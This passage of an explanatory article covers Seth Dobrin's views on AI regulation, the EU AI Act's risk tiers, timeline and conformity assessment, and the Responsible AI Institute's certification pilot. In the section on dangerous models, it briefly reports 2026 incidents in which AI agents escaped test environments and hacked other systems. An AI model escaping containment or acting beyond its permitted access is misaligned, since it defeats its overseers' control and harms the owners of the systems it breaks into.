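# Seth Dobrin on AI regulation and the EU AI Act

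## Dobrin's career and the structure of the EU AI Act

Seth Dobrin is a technology executive, investor and newsletter writer who was IBM's first global chief AI officer. He thinks that governments will have to regulate artificial intelligence and that the rules should focus on what an AI system does to people. He looks to technical standards and audits to make such rules work, much as in product safety. He has held up the European Union's AI Act as an example. The European Commission describes the Act as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI anywhere. The Act has changed since he first praised it, and a large part of it does not yet apply, so understanding his remarks requires knowing when he made them.

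### From IBM to ARYA Labs

Dobrin trained as a biologist and led data science work at the agriculture company Monsanto before moving to IBM, where he became global chief AI officer in February 2021. In the interview for Corinium Intelligence's *Top 100 Data Innovator 2022*, he described an idea he was promoting inside the company, "human-centered AI". The people building a system first ask who will use it and whom it will affect, and then work out which biases to worry about, what explanations people will need and how much privacy protection the data requires. This was business design advice unrelated to law, but it starts from the affected person, as his later test for regulation does.

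In April 2021, two months into the IBM job, he became an adviser to the Responsible AI Institute, a nonprofit that works on independent assessment and certification of AI. He left IBM in 2022 and became the Institute's president later that year, according to AI Business' *Former IBM AI Chief on New Nonprofit Role, Responsible AI Outlook*. He said he had been on its board for 18 months by then, which puts his appointment as president at around October 2022.

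After that his jobs overlap. DataIQ's 2023 profile *Seth Dobrin's path to power* lists him as chief executive of Trustwise, which helps organisations adopt generative AI safely. He also founded Qantm AI, an AI strategy consultancy. *Seth Dobrin*, a biography from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, lists him as Qantm AI's chief executive. By June 2024 he was writing on behalf of 1Infinity Ventures, a venture capital firm, in his newsletter Silicon Sands News. He describes the newsletter as weekly analysis for founders, executives and investors, and says it has over 29,000 subscribers. It is hard to establish when each of these jobs ended. The investor directory NFX Signal's *Investing Profile* marks all of them as current, including the presidency of the Institute.

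Dobrin co-founded ARYA Labs with Lukasz Chmiel in July 2025 and is its chief executive, according to BLLA's *Dr. Seth Dobrin*, a speaker biography from a hotel-industry group that held its conference in June 2026. ARYA Labs' *An A.I. Architecture Worth Billions Has a Mathematical Ceiling, New Proofs Show* (2026), a press release dated 15 June, also names him as chief executive. The company sells AI models that work from physical laws instead of statistical patterns, aimed at defence, pharmaceuticals, energy and other closely regulated industries.

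### What he has said, and when

Dobrin's public statements on regulation are few, and most of them are short. Interviewers asked him about his new job or about ChatGPT, and the law took up a few sentences of the answer. His newsletter pieces on the AI Act are longer, but their subject is the business that the Act will create. These are the main statements on regulation in general and on the EU in particular:

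- **Late 2022.** AI Business asked him about responsible AI and the White House's AI bill of rights. He answered that governments and influential companies were moving the industry in the right direction, and that "regulation is going to be required for this space".
- **5 April 2023.** On the American television programme PBS News Hour, in the segment by Bennett, Norris and Hastings, *The potential dangers as artificial intelligence grows more sophisticated and popular*, he said that the EU was regulating outcomes and that anything affecting a person's "health, wealth, or livelihood" should come under regulation.
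- **Probably 2024.** In DataIQ's *Dr Seth Dobrin*, an undated profile that mentions his place on a 2024 list, he named the difficulty of fitting models such as GPT and Gemini into the EU AI Act and two privacy laws as a significant challenge, and called the rules ambiguous.
- **June 2024.** The newsletter essay by Dobrin, *The EU AI Act Is a Gold Mine of Startup Ideas*, praises the Act as a landmark that encourages responsible innovation.
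- **17 September 2024.** The newsletter issue by Dobrin (2024), *The List*, sets out 41 products that companies could build to help others comply. It is a repost of a piece from June of that year.

None of these is a policy proposal with draft rules, and they don't fully agree with each other. In the DataIQ profile, Dobrin describes the regulations as ambiguous and says companies struggle with them, while in the June 2024 essay he says the same Act gives "clarity and direction" to the AI sector. Because the profile is undated, it doesn't show whether he changed his mind or was addressing two audiences, clients with compliance problems and investors.

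### How the Act came about

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration documentation requirement and legacy system grace period*. The two bodies that amend and pass EU laws then took three years to approve it. European Sources Online lists the steps. The Council, where the member states' governments sit, settled its position on 6 December 2022, and the European Parliament did so on 14 June 2023. They reached an informal agreement in December 2023. Parliament approved the final text in March 2024 and the Council in May. The Act was signed on 13 June 2024, published on 12 July, and entered into force on 1 August.

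When Dobrin said on television in April 2023 that the EU had an AI regulation, the EU had only a draft, and Parliament had not yet voted on its own version. His June 2024 essay has a firmer basis because the text was final by then.

*An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2026), an article for American lawyers, traces the Act's structure to Europe's product-safety regime. This comparison is useful for readers who expect something like a civil rights statute. Under product-safety law, the maker of a lift or a toy has to show that the product meets certain requirements before it goes on sale, and the authorities monitor the market afterwards. The AI Act treats many AI systems in the same way.

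This is also why the Act distinguishes between a provider and a deployer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's client note, calls them simply developers and users. A provider develops an AI system or puts it on the market, and a deployer uses the system in its own work. If a software company sells a credit-scoring system to a bank, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. If the bank builds the system itself and uses it under its own name, it is both. The loan applicant is neither and has no duties under the Act.

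### Four levels of risk

The Act takes what EU lawmakers call a risk-based approach, imposing heavier duties on uses of AI that can do more harm. The European Commission distinguishes four levels of risk.

The top tier covers practices that the Act bans outright. The Commission counts nine, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping the internet or camera footage indiscriminately to build facial recognition databases.

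High-risk systems are the tier below banned systems and are lawful under conditions. An AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a surgical robot, or because it serves one of the sensitive uses listed in the Act, including hiring, exam scoring, border control and lending. The provider must assess and reduce the system's risks, use good-quality data, and keep logs and detailed documentation. It must also give the deployer clear information, make human oversight possible, and reach a high level of accuracy and security. The deployer must oversee and monitor the system in use, and both companies must report serious incidents.

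Two statements connected with Dobrin do not clearly distinguish these levels. In his 2024 essay, Dobrin writes that the opening articles of the Act contain "prohibitions on high-risk practices", but the Act permits high-risk systems and regulates them. The BLLA biography describes defence, pharmaceuticals and energy as sectors "where probabilistic AI is illegal", but the Act contains no such ban. For example, it classes safety components in critical infrastructure as high-risk, whether or not they use probabilistic methods.

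The third level imposes transparency duties. People should know when they are talking to a chatbot, and providers of generative AI must make its output identifiable as artificial. Certain content, such as deepfakes, needs a visible label. The Act adds no rules for other AI systems. The Commission gives spam filters and video games as examples and says that the vast majority of AI systems now in use in the EU fall into this last group.

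### Credit scoring as an example

Credit scoring shows how the classification works, and it is close to the mortgage example that Dobrin himself used on television.

To determine whether a system is high-risk, the provider compares its intended purpose, meaning the use for which the provider designs and sells it, with a list at the back of the Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* reproduces. Any system on the list is in principle high-risk. Point 5 of the annex covers access to essential services, and the chapter on point 5(b) in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) concerns systems "intended to be used to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons" or to establish their credit score. A natural person is a human being, so point 5(b) does not cover software that rates only companies. The annex also exempts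 software for detecting financial fraud.

Some systems on the list can avoid the high-risk classification if the provider argues that they pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow clerical task. The provider must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market, register the system, and show the assessment to the authorities if they ask. But this exemption does not apply to any system that profiles people, under the wording of Article 6 that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their finances, so it includes credit scoring. Mondaq's *High Risk AI in Financial Services* explains that a system that scores people's credit is high-risk whatever else it can do.

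The type of model inside a system does not affect its category under this procedure. A small neural network and a very large one fall into the same category if both decide who gets a loan, though a simple statistical formula may raise the separate question of whether it counts as AI at all.

### The chapter on general-purpose models

A separate chapter of the Act applies to general-purpose AI models themselves. These models can do many different tasks and go into many products; the main example is the large language models behind chatbots. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not include this chapter. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, in the middle of the legislative process, and Parliament and the Council included the chapter in the deal they reached a year later.

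Classification by use did not easily fit such models, because a language model has no single intended purpose. The same model may write poems for one customer and sort job applications for another. The chapter therefore places duties on the model's provider regardless of how customers use it. The provider must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, respect copyright rules and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models so capable or widely used that they could cause what the Act calls systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk. A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts submitted to the Commission in July 2025, gives guidance on meeting these duties.

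Both sets of rules can apply to one product. If a company builds a credit-scoring system on top of a large language model, the model's developer is responsible for the model, and the company is responsible for the high-risk system.

### Where the Act stands in December 2026

The Act applies in stages, and in July 2026 the EU moved some of them. The change came through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. With these amendments, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* runs as follows:

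| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models, prohibitions and transparency |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions on AI that generates non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
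| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses on the Annex III list, credit scoring among them |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys |

Providers of general-purpose models thus had duties for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, has been able to demand technical documentation from these providers, evaluate their models, order corrections and impose fines. The Omnibus also gave it a larger share of the oversight of AI systems that run on general-purpose models. For the systems it oversees, the office can inspect a company's premises, copy its records and question its staff.

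The Omnibus delayed the start of the rules for high-risk systems, by sixteen months from August 2026 for the Annex III uses and by a year for regulated products. The European Union's legislators wrote in recital 40 of the amending law that they did this because the technical standards and guidance that companies need in order to comply were late, as were the national authorities that should supervise them. The Act also required the Commission to issue guidelines on classifying high-risk systems by 2 February 2026, but in May there was still only a draft.

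For systems already on sale, the delay is longer than the table shows. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system that reaches the market before the new date comes under the Act's high-risk duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but those used by private lenders have no such deadline. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system in November 2027 can keep using it to refuse mortgages for years without meeting the high-risk duties if the design stays the same.

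## Regulating outcomes rather than models

Dobrin made his fullest argument about what AI rules should cover in a few sentences of a six-minute PBS News Hour interview on 5 April 2023. Geoff Bennett asked him what companies could do to get large language models under control. Dobrin pointed to the EU, which he said was "regulating outcomes", and said that anything that affects a person's health, wealth or livelihood should be regulated. According to the transcript, PBS News Hour's *Potential dangers as AI grows more sophisticated and popular* (2023), he then said that the Responsible AI Institute judges an AI system by measuring the outcome and does not try to understand what the model is doing.

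His example was a mortgage. He said applicants care whether the outcome is biased, not whether the model is. They need to know why the lender made its decision, but they don't necessarily need an explanation of the model. That decision typically comes from "the interaction between the A.I. and the human". He returned to lending a month later in *What does responsible AI and machine learning look like for business leaders?*, a podcast from the compliance-training company LRN recorded on 9 May 2023. He said the people building a lending system have to consider both the underwriter, who uses the AI, and the loan applicant, who is affected by the result.

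In December 2022, the interviewer's introduction to RTInsights' *6Q4* (2022), a conversation with Dobrin, used the phrase "health, wealth, or livelihood" to define responsible AI and called the definition widely accepted. Dobrin later used the same words in the television broadcast to describe where the law should begin.

In his answer, Dobrin gave his views on which systems the law should cover and on what an assessor should look at. He presented the second view as a description of his institute's method. He did not say that legislators should ignore how models work.

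### The mortgage example in numbers

Measuring outcomes can reveal disparities between groups, as an example with invented figures shows. A bank uses an AI system to score mortgage applications, and its underwriters make the final decisions. The bank approves 600 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 420 of 1,000 in group B. The approval rates are 60% and 42%, and the ratio of the second to the first is 0.70, so group B applicants are 30% less likely to get a loan.

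An assessor can calculate this ratio without seeing the model, which is useful if the bank's supplier keeps the details secret. The ratio also reflects the underwriters' decisions, which supports Dobrin's point about the human and the AI. Suppose the AI recommended approving 600 people in group A and 540 in group B, a ratio of 0.90, and the underwriters then overruled it and refused 120 of the group B applicants. The ratio would fall to 0.70, and a test of the model alone would miss most of that gap.

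But the ratio doesn't reveal the cause. The same totals could arise if the bank treated everyone with a similar income identically:

| | Higher income | Lower income | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 480 of 600 approved | 120 of 400 approved | 600 of 1,000 approved |
| Group B | 192 of 240 approved | 228 of 760 approved | 420 of 1,000 approved |

In this version the bank approves 80% of higher-income applicants and 30% of lower-income applicants in both groups, so the whole gap comes from the difference in incomes. Lower income may be a legitimate reason to lend less, or the bank may be giving income more weight than repayment records justify. To find out, the assessor has to examine the model to see which factors it uses and how well they predict repayment.

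Rare errors can seriously harm an applicant but barely change the ratio, so nobody would find them in the totals. If the system confuses one group B applicant with a bankrupt person of the same name, and the bank wrongly refuses the loan, correcting the mistake raises approvals from 420 to 421 and the ratio from 0.700 to about 0.702.

The ratio also doesn't help a refused applicant who wants to know why. Dobrin asked for the reasons behind a decision as well as a measurement of outcomes, and to give those reasons, the bank has to know what affected the score and how the underwriter interpreted it. He remained interested in how models work internally. "Unlocking the Black Box," a November 2024 essay in his newsletter (listed in the index Silicon Sands News' *Responsible AI*), discusses explainable AI, meaning methods for making a model's workings intelligible, as an investment theme.

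### How far the AI Act regulates outcomes

Dobrin's description matches the Act's coverage fairly well. The Annex III list of high-risk uses includes hiring and credit scoring, which affect livelihood and wealth. But he said "anything", which is broader than the list. The Act exempts software for detecting financial fraud from the credit-scoring entry, although a false alarm can leave someone without access to their money. The list covers the pricing of life and health insurance but not car insurance.

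The description is less accurate about how the Act works. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, says that a lift might be an AI system on a strict reading of the Act's definition. The system's intended purpose keeps the law from covering everything that runs on a chip. Classification therefore depends on what a system is intended to do, before there are any results to measure.

Silicon Continent's critical essay *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* describes an American entrepreneur who was building a tool that adapts lessons to what each child has not yet understood. He told the essay's author that he would stay out of the European market because the product would soon be illegal there. He was exaggerating, since the Act permits high-risk systems that meet its requirements. But the tool is high-risk because it evaluates and directs learning, and it would stay high-risk even if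 every child who used it did better at school.

The provider also has to meet the main duties before the system goes on sale, when no bank has yet used it to refuse anyone. The Act sets no maximum gap between groups, so a provider could meet these requirements and the bank could still end up with a ratio of 0.70. A system that produced equal approval rates would break the rules if its provider kept no technical documentation. The legal scholar Bryan Choi describes the Act in almost the opposite way to Dobrin. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), he treats it as the typical example of an approach that focuses on the technological characteristics and risks of AI systems.

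Choi's description leaves out the Act's concern with use, and some of the Act's provisions deal with results. Providers must monitor high-risk systems after sale, and companies must report serious incidents. Article 86, which Dobrin lists in his 2024 essay on the Act, gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk systems. The deployer must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This is the part of the Act closest to what Dobrin asked for on television.

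Dobrin's phrase also suited the law better before it had a chapter on general-purpose models, though "regulating uses" would have been more accurate even then. According to the Green European Journal, the first drafts concentrated on systems with specific functions, such as scanning job applications.

### IBM's position on regulating use

IBM, Dobrin's former employer, has a similar-sounding position. In May 2023 two IBM executives, Montgomery and Rossi (2023), wrote that governments should avoid broad regulation "at the technology level" and put the strictest controls on the uses with the highest risk to society. Paul Burton, who ran IBM's Asia-Pacific business, told the Taipei Times in June 2024 that the principle was "not to regulate the development of technology, but to regulate the use of technology".

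Under IBM's version, governments should leave the development of the technology alone. Dobrin set no such limit on governments in the PBS interview, so it would be a mistake to read IBM's slogan into his remarks. He had left IBM in September 2022, and he said on the LRN podcast that he left partly because a senior executive always speaks for the company, whose views may differ from the executive's own.

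Two of his colleagues at the Responsible AI Institute, Casovan and Shankar, took a different position from IBM. In *Generative AI Needs Guardrails, Not a Pause*, they called for urgent regulation of the development of AI systems, "including at the use case level". They wanted rules on both development and use. Dobrin did not sign the article, so it shows what his institute was willing to publish, not necessarily what he thought.

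IBM is less strict about the distinction than its slogan suggests. In Fox Business' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*, Krishna praises bank regulators for regulating the use case. But he also accepts the US government's national security reviews of AI models, which regulate the technology itself, as long as they take days or weeks and don't turn into a "bloated bureaucracy".

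### What changed after ChatGPT

Dobrin's emphasis shifted as generative AI spread. In the early 2022 interview with Corinium Intelligence where he set out his human-centered design method, he predicted that large language models would start to find real production uses that year. But at a conference in June 2022, he called the language model GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2 "toys", according to The Next Web's *IBM’s human-centered approach is the only big tech blueprint AI startups should follow* (2022). He said IBM, which was building its own large models, was "very stringent about the type of data we will ingest", and he told the audience to "be ready for regulations". Choosing training data carefully is a control on the model itself, so even then he was not thinking only about outcomes.

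By April 2023 ChatGPT was open to everyone, and Dobrin had begun to worry about tools like it. He told PBS that engineers and data scientists had used the same technology for years in a closed beta, a test version open only to approved people, which let OpenAI learn from its users and correct faults. He said an early version would give out his Social Security number if asked, but later ones would not. He compared the public release to giving the world uranium without teaching people how to build a reactor, or handing out a biological agent without teaching them to control it.

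The uranium comparison supports rules on the model itself. Governments control who may hold uranium regardless of its intended use, and they don't wait to measure its effect on health. A closed beta similarly restricts access to the model before anyone knows all its uses. OpenAI also had to deal with the Social Security problem in its own system, since no bank or employer had deployed anything.

Dobrin did not draw that conclusion. He introduced the comparison by inviting viewers to pick their own "nihilistic metaphor", and when Bennett asked what should be done, he talked about outcomes. A remark like this in a short interview is weak evidence for a policy of licensing models, but it does show that he saw a danger in the open release that his mortgage test could not measure.

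The interview began with an open letter from more than 1,000 technology leaders and academics, who wanted all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the companies refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium, as Fortune (2023) reported. Dobrin's outcome test avoids this kind of rule, which is based on a model's power regardless of its use. He agreed that there was "some concern" and noted that the signatories also wanted assessment tools, which his institute builds. He did not say whether he supported the pause, on PBS or on the podcast in May. Casovan and Shankar rejected it, arguing that research would continue in secret, that governments could not yet enforce a halt, and that work on proteins and new drugs would suffer. Montgomery and Rossi also opposed a pause.

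On the podcast he moved closer to regulating the product itself. He compared AI to food and medicine and said it needed a public body like the US Food and Drug Administration. That agency decides whether a new drug can be sold, so it acts before any outcome occurs, but Dobrin didn't say which of its powers an AI regulator should have. He was also calm about where the technology was heading, saying that today's models were "regurgitating" information and that general AI was probably another 50 years away.

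In his 2024 essay, Dobrin praises the AI Act, which by then regulated general-purpose models directly. He lists the duties for models with systemic risk, including standardised evaluations, cybersecurity and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. These duties apply whether the model is used for mortgages or anything else. In *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) see the Act's chapter on general-purpose models as a shift from reactive to proactive governance, but doubt how enforceable it will be. Dobrin presents the chapter as one more part of the framework and does not discuss how it fits with measuring outcomes.

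Silicon Sands News' *AI Safety* index lists a newsletter essay of 24 September 2024 titled "Crash Testing, Seatbelts & Speed Limits". The title combines crash tests, which apply to the car, with speed limits, which apply to the driver. According to the subtitle, both developers and deployers are responsible for product safety, a broader position than the one he took on PBS. His book does little to resolve this difference. The publisher presents *AI iQ for a Human-Focused Future* (Dobrin, 2025) as arguing for business strategy first and technology second, and the opening chapters have titles about value, culture and organisational structure.

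### Models that are dangerous before anyone uses them

Outcome-based regulation works least well for general-purpose models that can do harm whatever their intended use. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on managing the risks of the most advanced models, contrasts high-risk applications, where the danger comes from a specific deployment, with powerful general-purpose models, where it can come from the model's capabilities. The Act therefore bases duties for such models on computing power and assessed capability as well as context of use.

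Dobrin's 2023 description of models as regurgitating the internet is out of date, though it made this objection easy to set aside. A California State Assembly committee paper distinguishes automated decision systems, which can wrongly deny people jobs or care, from frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones. The mortgage example involves only the first category. The paper notes that the latest frontier models can carry out certain research tasks on their own at the level of a graduate student.

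In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters reported in December, citing Bloomberg, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies. Because the agents were being tested, there was no customer, no loan decision and no intended purpose on a list. The hacks were an outcome, and a rule that covers "anything" affecting wealth might apply to them, but only after they had happened. Even the Act's rules on models may not apply. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, that some lawyers think a research exemption puts such testing outside the law.

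Waiting for harm to occur can also make risks harder to discover. In the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Ramakrishnan argues that developers who expect to be liable for harm have a reason not to investigate or disclose poorly understood risks. Society depends on those developers to find the risks, so Ramakrishnan wants rules that apply before harm occurs. Dobrin did not propose relying on lawsuits, but any system that acts only on measured harm has the same problem.

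The best reply in defense of use-based rules comes from the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2024). He argues that the maker of a model can't guarantee that nobody will ever use it to do harm, any more than the maker of a web browser or a word processor can. If the law holds makers responsible anyway, he says, only large companies with well-funded legal teams will be able to build general-purpose tools. Howard would instead regulate how people apply AI in the fields where it could do the most damage, such as medicine, the justice system and essential infrastructure.

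This is a good argument against blaming a developer for everything its customers do, but it applies less well to the 2026 incidents, in which the developers were running the agents themselves. A defender of use-based rules could answer that testing is also a use, and that a laboratory running an agent should have a deployer's duties. That would cover the incidents without holding anyone liable for someone else's misuse. But regulators would then have to decide which tests need strict containment, which would require knowing what the model can do.

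## Standards, audits and the market for compliance

In the PBS News Hour interview, Dobrin also compared the Responsible AI Institute's work to the safety marks on light bulbs, saying that every bulb has a CE or UL stamp and that his institute builds ways to check AI against global standards. UL, an American testing company, must test a product before the manufacturer can use its mark. The CE mark, by contrast, is the manufacturer's own declaration that a product meets EU law, and for a light bulb nobody outside the company has to confirm it before sale. The Institute set out to offer something like the UL mark, while the AI Act relies mostly on manufacturers' own declarations.

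### From a standard to a certificate

A standard lists requirements, such as keeping records of how a company tests its AI. Before anyone can check a company against a standard, someone has to turn the requirements into questions and decide what evidence would answer them. The result is a conformity assessment scheme. The Standards Council of Canada's *AI accreditation pilot lessons learned report* (2024) describes three roles. A scheme owner writes and updates the questions. A conformity assessment body, such as an accounting firm, audits companies against the scheme and certifies those that pass. An accreditation body, in Canada the Standards Council itself, checks that the auditors are competent.

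The Responsible AI Institute was a scheme owner and planned to license its questions to auditors. Its scheme assesses one AI system in one use, not the whole company. According to the Institute's 2022 post about a pilot project in Canada, its staff adapt a general assessment to each use by identifying the harms that the use could cause, adjusting the questions to those harms and to the relevant laws, and writing a guide for the auditor. Dobrin called the added modules "cartridges" when he spoke to AI Business.

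The first three uses were hiring, lending and detecting skin disease, according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *First Independent Certification of Responsible AI Launches* (2023), an interview with the Institute's partnerships director, Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac. Each assessment had 89 to 100 questions, and assessors scored the company's maturity on each from 0 to 5. They combined the scores into results for six areas: explainability, data and system operations, accountability, consumer protection, bias and fairness, and robustness.

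This doesn't quite match Dobrin's statement to PBS that the Institute measured outcomes and did not try to understand the model. Explainability is one of the six areas, and a maturity score mainly reflects how well a company manages its AI. A lender could have excellent procedures for detecting bias and still approve far fewer applicants from one group.

### Self-assessment before certification

Dobrin told AI Business in late 2022 that few organisations were ready for audits. The Institute had therefore let companies use the same questions to check themselves (a first-party assessment) or to have a second party, such as a hired adviser, check their work. Companies that were ready could still get a certification audit from an independent third party.

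He compared this to SOC 2, a report that software and cloud companies commission to show customers that they protect data. The company describes its controls, such as who can open customer files, and an independent accounting firm examines them against criteria from the American accountants' professional body. Customers can then read one report instead of each sending their own inspectors. Dobrin's self-assessment resembles the practice run that many companies do first to find gaps. A company that had only checked itself against the Institute's questions would have no equivalent independent report to show customers.

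Škopac recommended the self-service version mainly for low-risk systems. Most members went through the questions with the Institute in a workshop, which some membership packages included. Members also funded the Institute, which had no grants or government money at the time. It therefore mattered that accredited auditors from other organisations would issue the certificates, although they did not do so in the Canadian pilot.

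### What became of the Canadian pilot

The Responsible AI Institute announced the pilot on 26 May 2022 in *RAI Institute and Standards Council of Canada Launch First AI Certification Pilot*, a few months before Dobrin became president. In late 2022 he described it as a nearly finished pilot on automated lending. The Cybersecurity Law Report reported in spring 2023 that the accounting firm EY was using the Institute's questions to assess automated lending at ATB Financial, a bank in Alberta. The Standards Council appeared ready to approve the scheme by that summer.

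In the pilot that the Standards Council of Canada described in September 2024, however, EY assessed ATB's organisation against a draft of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how a company manages its AI. The Institute, not EY, used the Institute's scheme to assess a single AI system, which did not decide on loans. The Responsible AI Institute's *Responsible AI Certification Scheme Successfully Piloted with SCC, ATB and FAIRLY AI* identifies the system as "Next Best Conversation", a tool that suggests what bank staff should discuss with a customer. The participants treated it as low-risk. In their accounts, neither the Council nor the Institute explains what happened to the lending assessment.

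The tool received a provisional certification from the Institute, which had written the questions and scored the answers. The recipient, ATB, was a member of the Institute, which had helped to build its responsible AI practice. As safeguards, the Institute could not coach ATB during the assessment, and a separate company, Fairly AI, helped to test some of the controls. But the pilot did not test the independent audit that the scheme was designed for. The Standards Council noted that the Institute had no formal auditor and that trained assessors could improve the process next time.

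The pilot was more useful as a trial of the questions. The Institute removed or changed about five of roughly 100. In the other assessment, EY and ATB struggled most to establish whether they had found all of the bank's AI models, because teams outside the usual technical groups also use AI and suppliers build it into ordinary business software.

The Standards Council's report records no approval of the Responsible AI Institute's scheme. The Council's next step was an accreditation programme for ISO/IEC 42001. By 2026 the Institute said on its website, "We issue badges, not certifications", and added that it was not a compliance auditor. However, its *Verification Badges* page still refers to a certification for a company's governance programme. It is unclear whether Dobrin was still president when the Institute moved away from certifying AI systems.

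### How the AI Act checks a high-risk system

The Act also uses standards and conformity assessments, but it leaves most of the checking to the provider. For a credit-scoring system, the procedure is as follows:

1. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies, to write technical standards for the Act's requirements.
2. The Commission publishes a reference to each finished standard, known as a harmonised standard, in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume the system meets the requirements that the standard covers. A provider can ignore the standard but then has to show compliance in another way.
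3. The provider assesses its own system, a procedure called internal control. It checks its quality management, its technical documentation and its plan for monitoring the system after sale.
4. The provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the system in an EU database.

No outsider has to approve the system at any point. Other systems may need a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has authorised to carry out these assessments. Kaminski and Selbst explain which procedure applies:

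| High-risk system | Who does the assessment |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The provider, if it follows harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them; otherwise a notified body |
| Other uses on the Annex III list, including credit scoring and hiring | The provider |
| AI in regulated products, such as lifts | A third party, under the procedure in the product's own safety law |

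The Act therefore requires less outside checking of a credit-scoring system than the certification audit that Dobrin's institute designed. In his programme, companies could use self-assessment to prepare for an audit, but under the Act it is the last check before sale. The EU's data protection authorities called unsuccessfully for third-party checks while legislators were drafting the Act. Critics say this shows that the Act does not take fundamental rights seriously enough. The argument for self-assessment, which comes from EU product law, is that the manufacturer knows the product best. That is often true, but the manufacturer also has the most to gain from a favourable result.

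Government checks come later. The provider must keep its documentation for ten years, and authorities can demand it, inspect the training data and order the provider to withdraw the system. A provider that misleads them can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of annual revenue. Kaminski and Selbst still call the approach "relatively light-touch". They also point out that the documentation is for governments, not the public, so someone refused a loan could not use it to check the provider's claims.

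### How far the standards have got

The presumption of conformity is only useful once there are standards to follow. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

CEN-CENELEC finished the first standard for the EU AI Act in 2026. Its *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it on 30 July as a quality management standard for organisations that provide AI systems in any sector. The standard gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The other standards were still in development that month. For now, a company that sells credit-scoring software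 can get a presumption that it manages quality properly, but not that its scores are accurate or that its training data represents the people it scores.

A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard from the Canadian pilot, would not fill the gap. In a webinar presentation, the British standards body BSI (2026) compared the standard with the Act's quality management requirements in Article 17. It found that the standard did not cover the required reporting of serious incidents or communication with authorities, and that companies could choose which of its data controls to apply. A company that followed Dobrin's advice to align with global standards would therefore be only partly compliant in Europe.

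The delay could lead to more outside checks on biometric systems. If a provider has no harmonised standard or Commission substitute to follow when the duties start in December 2027, it will have to use a notified body, which is an independent assessor.

The standards bodies also strongly influence what the law means in practice. The Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", for example, and a standard can determine what that means for a credit score. The public can see little of how private organisations make such choices. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), a notice of 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the process more open.

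### The "gold mine" and the 41 products

In his June 2024 essay, Dobrin called the Act "a gold mine of startup ideas". He argued that every duty in it creates a problem for companies that a startup can solve. He also argued that clear rules would encourage investment and that companies that complied early would win customers' trust. He predicted that venture capital firms backing such startups would earn substantially better returns than those that did not.

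The list that followed gives each product a name, the articles it serves, its features, its likely customers and a "moat", meaning something that would keep competitors out. These three could all serve a provider of credit-scoring software or the bank that uses it:

- **LogKeeper AI** serves Articles 12 and 19, which require high-risk systems to record events automatically and providers to keep those records. It would store the logs and make them searchable, so that someone investigating a refused mortgage could see what the system did that day.
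- **ConformAI** serves Articles 41 to 43 and 47. It would guide a provider through internal control and generate the declaration of conformity automatically. This would save work, but it could also turn the only check before sale into a form that software fills in.
- **ExplainAI** serves Article 86, the right to an explanation. It would produce an understandable account of a decision, such as a mortgage refusal.

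In his summary of the Act, Dobrin places the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, in Article 25 instead of Article 65. He also says Articles 13 to 15 focus on risk management, data quality and governance, but they cover information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy and security. Risk management is in Article 9 and data governance in Article 10. He repeats the mistake about Articles 13 to 15 in his list of product ideas, where RiskManage AI serves "Articles 13-15, 20". Another product would help providers with "ISO/IEC marking", although the Act requires CE marking. CodeComply AI appears twice with the same article and features, so the list contains only 40 distinct ideas.

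The mistakes don't affect his main point, because companies need risk management tools whatever the article number. But they make the list an unreliable guide to the law, and a founder who built RiskManage AI from it would start with the wrong requirements.

### Compliance costs and innovation

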